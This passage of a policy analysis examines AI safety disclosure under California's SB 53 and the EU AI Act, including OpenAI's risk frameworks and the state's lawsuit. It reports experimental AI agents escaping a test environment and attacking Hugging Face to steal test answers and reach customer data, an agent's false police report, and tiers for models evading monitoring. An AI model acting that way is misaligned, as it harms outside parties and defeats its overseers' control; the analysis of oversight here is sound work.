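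OpenAI's use of two documents could limit what the state can enforce. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its official framework. If only the May document counts as that framework, OpenAI could break a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework without violating this rule. But a court might treat both documents as binding, because OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices. The state could also argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is a separate violation.

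The May framework is loosely worded in places. OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, and it adjusts safeguards to each model "as appropriate". It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but doesn't define those levels. The framework's tables only describe what a model in each risk tier can do, and its section on safeguards doesn't mention the tiers, so the text does not support Forlini's report that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier.

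A critic would therefore find it harder to repeat the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint under the new document. OpenAI may have had a technical reason for the looser wording, since the right safeguards depend on how a company releases a model as well as what the model can do. But any company's lawyers would also have a reason to prefer looser wording, because a precise promise is easier to break and, since January, breaking one can lead to a fine.

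### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini found that OpenAI gave no risk tiers in its safety reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

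The complaint is not equally strong for all four of the framework's risk categories:

| Category | Tiers in the May framework | In the three safety reports | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | No tier, but GPT-6 Astra has the top rating under the Preparedness Framework | Only attacks the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | No tier | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
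| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier | Not a listed category |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly provisional | No tier, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover this risk | Yes, if the model evades control |

The complaint is weak on harmful manipulation. Forlini says OpenAI promised a tier from one to three in every category of its framework, but OpenAI never defined tiers for manipulation. It called its approach "exploratory" and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is also not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, so OpenAI probably included it because of the European code.

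Readers lost little information about cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which according to Forlini means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. The May framework describes tier 3 in similar terms, so a reader with both documents could have guessed the tier.

OpenAI can also point out that it never explicitly promised to publish tier numbers. In the framework, it promises to record its assessment results in a report on each model and to publish "details of these assessments" when the model launches. It uses the tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". Its lawyers could argue that the Preparedness Framework ratings are the promised details with different labels.

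That defence is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for that category. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment it makes under its official framework, along with the results. OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that it tests each covered model before deployment for signs that the model's risks have reached a new tier. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in this way but published no summary, it probably violated the law. If it did not make the assessment, it seems to have departed from its own framework, which would probably also be a violation.

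OpenAI could avoid this dilemma if it had published the relevant findings under another heading. It lists deception and self-improvement among the causes of loss of control, and a long safety report might well include tests of both. But OpenAI did not point to any such passage in its reply to Forlini. It could also have put the tiers in a separate, unpublished report. That might satisfy the framework, but SB 53 requires publication.

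The missing tier would have shown how capable GPT-6 Astra was of deceiving people and evading their control. A tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have heavily prompted it to. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and in tier 3, the people monitoring a model cannot reliably rule out that it is evading their control. Customers had good reason to ask which tier GPT-6 Astra was in, because OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of a test environment in July, two months before the company released the model.

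If a court found a violation in each of the three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million. It could be higher if the court counted each missing assessment separately.

### An attack by models that owed no report

OpenAI's July incident exposed a different limit of SB 53. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

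SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that a company makes available to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for these experimental models. For models that a large developer uses internally, the law relies on confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The developer must send a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

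It is not clear that the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do this outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

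Hugging Face described stolen test answers and exposed datasets, not deaths, injuries or losses of a billion dollars, so the first three categories of reportable incident probably do not apply. The fourth might apply. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke an escape. But the state would also have to show that the models used deception and that their behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue in good faith that SB 53 did not require it to report that hundreds of its agents had attacked another business.

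Even if OpenAI had reported the attack, the state would not have had to tell anyone else, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual public summary of anonymised, combined figures. The summary will not link incidents to companies, so nobody could build a tracker from it.

### The state's lawsuit

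California moved quickly once the attack became public. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena.

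In the announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case is therefore mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told people about them, rather than the missing risk tiers.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. The state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. That is strong evidence that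 Bonta is not using the suit to collect SB 53's fines of up to $1 million.

The state could still cite SB 53 in a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, since a business practice can be "unlawful" under that law because it breaks another statute. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" and of giving the public misleading assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct if the policies are part of a company's official framework and the statements concern catastrophic risk.

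Those conditions help explain why the state would prefer the older laws. To win under SB 53, it might have to prove that the experimental models had passed the computing threshold and that OpenAI's framework applied to them. OpenAI limits the framework mainly to models it has deployed externally, and includes internal ones only "in some cases". Under the older laws, the state can allege an unfair or fraudulent practice without proving either point. SB 53 leaves that option open because its duties add to those in other laws, under closing provisions that appear in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

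The older law has smaller fines per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the penalty could be far larger. The state is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order to stop them, either of which could cost OpenAI more than the fines.

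Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. This does not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53, since most of the incidents may have been too minor to count as critical. But people outside the company learned the approximate total from a state investigation, not from anything the transparency law required OpenAI to publish.

Even the investigators say they got little from OpenAI, which they accuse of answering their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes both replies. Other companies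 may have the same problem, but that would be a reason to investigate them as well and would not justify how OpenAI monitored its own tests.

### Who else can act

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for a court order instead of fines. They filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) four days before Bonta's suit. The incidents they cite involve more than one company and include the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library.

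Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. If they succeed, companies will have to answer to people other than the Attorney General, who has limited staff and may have other priorities. Relying on one enforcer can be risky. In clinical trials, only the FDA could fine sponsors for reporting results late, and it never did.

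SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

The law's whistleblower protection could matter a great deal for disputes like the one over risk tiers. The Midas Project could see that OpenAI's reports lacked a tier for loss of control, but it couldn't see whether OpenAI had done the assessment, which an employee on the safety team would know. The protection covers only employees responsible for managing these risks, so an engineer who finds a problem but doesn't have that responsibility has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

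### Pressure to strengthen the law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the version already in force. A company can break a law and still sincerely want clearer rules after a serious failure, and it also benefits from rules that impose the same costs on its competitors. But asking for a stronger law is easier than publishing a missing assessment, so the request is weak evidence of how well OpenAI will comply.

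The events of 2026 suggest which amendments would make the most difference. One would require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment and attacks someone else's computers, even if nobody is hurt. Another would restore the independent audits that legislators dropped. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have found out whether the company had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, which the Midas Project could only infer from what was missing. An audit would take the company time and money and might miss things, but it would not depend on an employee's willingness to come forward.

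Congress could also override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November. If Congress overrode state laws without setting its own deadline for safety reports, the companies would again decide when to publish.

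## Reports to a regulator under the EU AI Act

California requires large AI companies to publish their safety reports. The European Union asks for far more detail, but companies send it to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and may publish only a summary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

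The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts, sets out the details of reporting. A company can use the code's Safety and Security chapter to show that it complies with the Act, although following the code is not conclusive proof.

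### What a model report contains

A company that signs the chapter promises to write a "Model Report" before it places a model on the EU market. The report must include:

- how the company built the model, how it intends the model to behave, and the standing instructions it gives the model;
- a detailed justification for why the remaining risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
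- all test results relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one;
- the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a sensible precaution because they prevent a company from picking only the answers that make its model look safe. The AI Office can also ask for more. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have fallen far short of this standard.

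No company would willingly publish everything on the list. Its development plans would help competitors, and a full account of what the model can do without safeguards might help attackers. The White House and Seoul pledges let companies withhold such material from everyone, whereas the code requires them to give it to the regulator, though not to the public.

### When the report is due

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. It can take up to 15 more business days to provide the full report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must immediately supply an interim report that justifies the release and describes any material change in the wider risks.

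Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the code existed, but it shows how strict the code's deadline is. The longest possible extension, fifteen business days from 25 March 2025, would have ended on 15 April, and Google would have owed the justification three weeks before that. Google published its short model card on 16 April, which would have been one day late.

The code also requires a company to revise its report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has become materially more capable through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the revision before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

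These rules are clearer than SB 53 about releases like Google's February 2026 update to its Deep Think mode. If the update made the model materially more capable in ways the existing report did not cover, Google probably had to send the AI Office a revised report before launch. Google may well have sent one, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### How little has to be public

Under the code, companies promise to publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. Companies don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code sets no date for publication.

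A company could argue that publishing is unnecessary once the AI Office has the full report. The best reply is that outside researchers often spot weaknesses in a company's tests, so publication helps to assess the risks. The transparency measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. The condition matters less for companies covered by SB 53, because the California law requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments anyway.

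### Who signed the code

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. A later list from the European Commission names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear immediately. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that requires model reports. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach" and that no Chinese companies signed.

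Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation. The AI Act still applies to Meta, as it does to every provider that sells a covered model in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. They also do not get the legal certainty that signatories receive, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

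Because Meta refused to sign the code of practice, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the Act, and the AI Office has to judge them without an agreed list of what a report should contain. Meta also never promised to meet the code's deadlines, such as the 15-business-day limit. If it reported a month after a release, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's more general duties that this was too late.

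### The fines and when they began

*Article 101*, the Act's penalty clause, caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

The Commission can impose a fine if a company, intentionally or through negligence, does any of the following:

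- breaks the Act's rules for these models;
- fails to supply information the Commission has formally requested, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made in a code of practice, which gives companies another reason to sign one.

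Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, confirms that these powers began on 2 August 2026. An amending law passed in 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the official text, consolidated to 27 July, marks no change to the fines for model providers. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the rules become enforceable only in August 2027 for models that already existed in August 2025. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to retire more than a year before that date.

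*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to send a company its preliminary findings before fining it and to allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. It can keep the model off the market if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. That could be a more immediate threat than a fine to a company about to launch its main product.

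### The first requests for information

On 24 August, within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked about security, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor their models' use. She would not name the recipients. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

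Two companies were named in October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Under a voluntary pledge, the inquiry might have ended with those documents.

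The cases may also show the limits of the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers told reporters that testing falls under its research exemption. The code's signatories, who include both companies, accepted that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code, so that promise may not settle whether the Act covers testing. SB 53's duty to publish has a similar gap.

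### How OpenAI applies the code

In its May 2026 framework, which puts the European duties into practice, OpenAI promises to write a model report for each covered model. Under the code, the AI Office receives these reports, so it should be able to see any assessment of GPT-6 Astra for loss of control. The Midas Project could not find such an assessment in the published reports.

The company made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The Commission therefore has a company inside the EU to hold to account.

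The May document is only a public summary. Signatories must also give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. OpenAI's public summary contains no such estimate, though the AI Office may have one. People outside the office would probably find it more useful than much of what OpenAI published.

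OpenAI also describes the six-monthly updates in looser terms than the code does. Under the code, a company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have not changed. OpenAI writes that no update is necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". If a model became no more skilled over six months but started to deceive its users more often, OpenAI's exception might apply even though the code's would not.

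The difference may not matter much, because OpenAI separately promises to revise a report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, as more frequent deception could. But OpenAI would first have to judge the change serious enough, whereas the six-monthly update was meant to require no such judgement.

### What outsiders cannot see

The main advantage of a confidential report is that the regulator can check it. The AI Office can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Readers of a public system card usually have to trust the company's account of its own results. Before August 2026, even the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that when the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, a spokesperson could say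 only that it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began.

The disadvantage is that nobody else can tell how many reports are missing. Under the code, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials of their incidents. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI told the officials after it published the post, and Benifei could have checked the date if there were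 a public record of incident reports.

Mistral has not published a framework. As a signatory of the code, it must give the AI Office one if any of its models poses systemic risk, but the public can't tell whether it has done so or how good any such framework is.

The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, which lets outsiders check compliance. In January 2026, seven months before the Commission could fine anyone, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face had published detailed ones. Journalists could make this comparison by looking for the summaries, but nobody outside the AI Office could have made it for model reports. In August the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright,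 including developers that had not published the required summary.

Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office reads the reports it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, but its members have signed confidentiality declarations. The FDA's record is a reason for caution, because that agency could see confidential trial files and still left thousands of overdue results for a public tracker to list.

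The AI Office could reduce the problem by listing each model's launch date beside the date its report arrived, which would not expose any trade secrets. The code's reporting and transparency measures do not provide for such a list. For now, the person most likely to reveal a missing report is an employee, who can use the AI Office's secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel. The European Commission promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office will also treat what it receives through both channels confidentially.

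## Why disclosure promises lapse

Sponsors and AI companies have missed disclosure duties under laws as well as pledges, with deadlines and without them. Four cases from medicine and four from AI compare as follows:

| Case | Clear duty? | Date? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | What was delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial-results law | Mostly, since 2017 | One year after primary completion | The FDA and a public tracker | Usually nothing, and no fines by July 2026 | About 40% on time, 78% eventually |
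| British universities on the EU register | Yes | One year after the trial ends | A public tracker, then a parliamentary committee | A letter, perhaps a summons | 51% of due results in 2018, 93% in 2021, at 20 major universities |
| FDA pre-notices | Yes, each names a trial | 30 days | The FDA | A formal notice, then a possible fine | Over 90% of recipients reported |
| Medical Research Council's registration rule | Yes | 12 months after the trial starts | The funder | Suspended funding | 98% complied |
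| White House and Seoul pledges | No | Only for the Seoul frameworks | Nobody officially | Criticism | 5 of 16 companies earned credit for reporting safety evaluations; 10 of 16 published frameworks on time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 | Disputed | No | Journalists and campaigners | Criticism | Reports after 22 days, never, and after about 42 days |
| California's SB 53 | On timing, but not on detail | By release | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Reports on major models, with disputed gaps |
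| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for signatories | By market launch | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover | Not public |

The eight cases are not independent. For example, the pre-notices enforce the US trial-results law, and the three model releases fell under the White House and Seoul pledges. The table's last column also mixes different measures. The cases still help to test five possible causes.

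### Vague scope

The scope of the pledges best explains the missing report on GPT-4.1, and their vagueness allowed Google's "experimental" defence. Wang and colleagues add that the White House made the same requests of very different companies, including some that largely do not develop models.

The US law on reporting clinical trial results is good evidence that vague wording is not the main reason disclosure promises lapse. The Final Rule settled most disputes about which trials the law covers in 2017, but sponsors still report results on time for only about 40% of trials. Clear wording lets outsiders prove a breach, but someone still has to enforce the rules.

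### A report due after the benefit

Once a company has launched its model, or a researcher has spent the grant, they have little more to gain from publishing the report. This may be one reason researchers register trials more reliably than they report results.

A British funder, the Health Technology Assessment programme, withheld 10% of a study's money until the researchers published their full report. After 2002, 98% of its studies were published, according to Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* Withholding money can't fully explain this rate, because the programme also published the reports in its own journal, which spared researchers the risk of rejection.

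A French government funder also holds back 10%. *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* (Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues, 2024) found six studies with this funding at Rennes University Hospital that had no available results, although €261,047 was being withheld. The researchers said publication was under way for five of the six.

Timing is probably not decisive either. Most sponsors that received an FDA pre-notice reported within weeks, long after they had finished the trial.

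### No one assigned to check

A promise can lapse because nobody inside the organisation is responsible for it. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, a study of oncologists' views, quotes one investigator as saying there was "nobody really in charge" of trials spread over 30 or 40 sites. British universities had the same problem before a parliamentary committee wrote to them.

American academic centres have since assigned more staff time to registering trials and reporting results. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, the median centre had 8% of a full-time post for this work in the first survey, published in 2018, and half a post in 2023. The share with a policy on reporting results rose from 35% to 68%. The national on-time rate barely changed over roughly the same period, though it also covers companies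 and smaller institutions. The extra staff may have helped more with reporting overdue results from old trials than with reporting new results on time.

Outside checkers can also fail if the organizations they check can safely ignore them. Spanish and French sponsors stayed at the bottom of a public ranking for years. After Google began defending its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took two weeks to publish a model card.

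### No expected penalty

The expected cost of a fine is its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. A trial sponsor that has received no formal notice owes at most $15,107. At a 1% chance of paying, the expected cost would be about $151, and the real chance was lower because the FDA had never fined anyone. Alix-Doucet and colleagues estimated that posting one trial's results would take about a day on the US registry and five days on the European one. For many sponsors, that work would cost more than the expected fine.

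A sponsor that cared only about fines would therefore report nothing. Since 78% of due trials eventually have results, most sponsors must have other reasons to report, such as professional duty or a funder's good opinion. British universities cleared their backlogs without facing fines. Even an unused fine may have an effect, because staff at American centres use each annual increase in the maximum to remind colleagues of the law.

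The maximum fine under SB 53 is also small for a large AI company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would cost it less than an hour's revenue. The EU maximum of 3% would cost it $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

### Freedom to rewrite the promise

Some promises lapse because the companies that made them can rewrite them, a problem mostly confined to AI. Several AI companies have weakened their own pledges to pause development, whereas a clinical trial sponsor cannot amend the law that sets its deadline. Legal penalties may further tempt companies to weaken their commitments, as the loose wording of OpenAI's SB 53 framework suggests.

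The freedom to rewrite promises cannot explain why trial results are late, or why Google took 22 days to publish its first card. Trial reporting was best when an organisation with some power over the sponsors asked for specific missing items. Those sponsors also had clear duties, so the cases can't show exactly how much each factor contributed. But the US law had a fairly clear duty, a deadline and a public tracker, and most reports were still late. The best single explanation for late trial results is therefore that sponsors were unlikely to face any consequence. AI promises lapse for this reason too, and also because they are vague and companies are free to rewrite them.

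### Concealment or low priority

Researchers rarely say they are hiding a bad result. Song and colleagues reviewed 54 surveys of why medical studies had gone unpublished. Across the surveys that gave figures, investigators blamed lack of time or low priority for a median of 33% of unpublished studies, and an unimportant or negative result for 12%. In the typical survey, researchers had never submitted 85% of the unpublished studies to a journal.

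The French survey shows why these answers need checking. Investigators at Rennes blamed lack of time for 18 unpublished studies and negative results for only three. But Alix-Doucet and colleagues found that the odds of publication were 4.7 times as high for studies with a positive main result as for those with a negative one. If a negative study had a 20% chance of publication, a similar positive one would have about a 54% chance. The estimate comes from only 93 studies at one hospital, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 14.

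The investigators may still have been telling the truth. A busy researcher with two unfinished papers will probably write up the more exciting one, so bad results can go unpublished because of overwork, without anyone deciding to suppress them. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little sign of this in the economics studies they examined, where 64% of the available results were null.

Commercial concealment does not appear to be the main reason trial results go unreported. *The TrialsTracker*, a paper on the first automated tracker, found in 2016 that 27% of industry trials lacked results, compared with 56% of those in the "other" category, which includes universities. Companies varied widely, however. Results were missing for 66% of Sanofi's trials and 38% of Novartis's. Automated searches also miss some published results. At Rennes, a similar tool missed 26 of the 36 studies whose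 main results were available.

Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for AI companies. Google had time to publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark scores on launch day, so it chose which document to finish first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored IBM at 95 out of 100. The much smaller companies Writer and AI21 Labs also scored far above Google and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency.

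Low priority is still different from concealment, and several kinds of evidence could help to tell them apart:

- **When the company finished its tests.** A complete report that sat unpublished for weeks would suggest concealment, while tests still running at launch would suggest haste.
- **Whether bad results come out later than good ones.** Google's delayed report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but one model is not a pattern.
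- **Which items are missing.** In the White House audit, OpenAI earned credit for reporting safety evaluations but not for reporting appropriate uses, which it had little reason to hide.
- **What employees wrote at the time.** Internal messages could show whether managers knew a report was due and why they delayed it.

Outsiders can see which items are missing, but they usually need an auditor, a court or a whistleblower to learn the rest. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate choice from carelessness. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, which could describe either.

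### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies made a similar promise in 1989. Public trust had collapsed after the accident at Bhopal in India killed thousands, so the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any members for failing to comply.

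King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting their emissions by toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and type. Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than similar firms. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen progress and might have credited the programme.

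In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not adequately accounted for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. In their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they tried to correct for these differences, partly by using firms' membership of the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

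The same two economists found that the programme had a much better effect on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, while its neighbours bear most of the cost of its pollution. Similarly, all 16 AI companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models could do, but few reported safety evaluations.

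The programme made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the codes had originally required procedures rather than particular levels of pollution, so a plant could follow them without polluting less.

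The wider legal setting may matter more. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had a poor compliance record. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions, so threatening a company into a pledge may not work well.

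King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a US disclosure law already required both to report their toxic emissions. AI has no comparable public record, so researchers would struggle to test AI companies' pledges the same way.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

Thousands of organisations sponsor clinical trials, but only a few dozen companies develop advanced AI models. With so few companies, reporters can notice a missing AI report without special software, but if one company backs away from its commitment, its rivals can use that as an excuse to do the same. Leading AI developers resemble the largest trial sponsors, which report far more reliably than small ones, so the average sponsor is a poor guide to how reliably Google should report.

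Trial sponsors fill in a standard table, while AI companies design their own reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. Scores therefore depend heavily on what the scorer looks for. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, among the top scores, in a framework that gives most weight to safety. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100 on an index that also covers training data, computing power and use.

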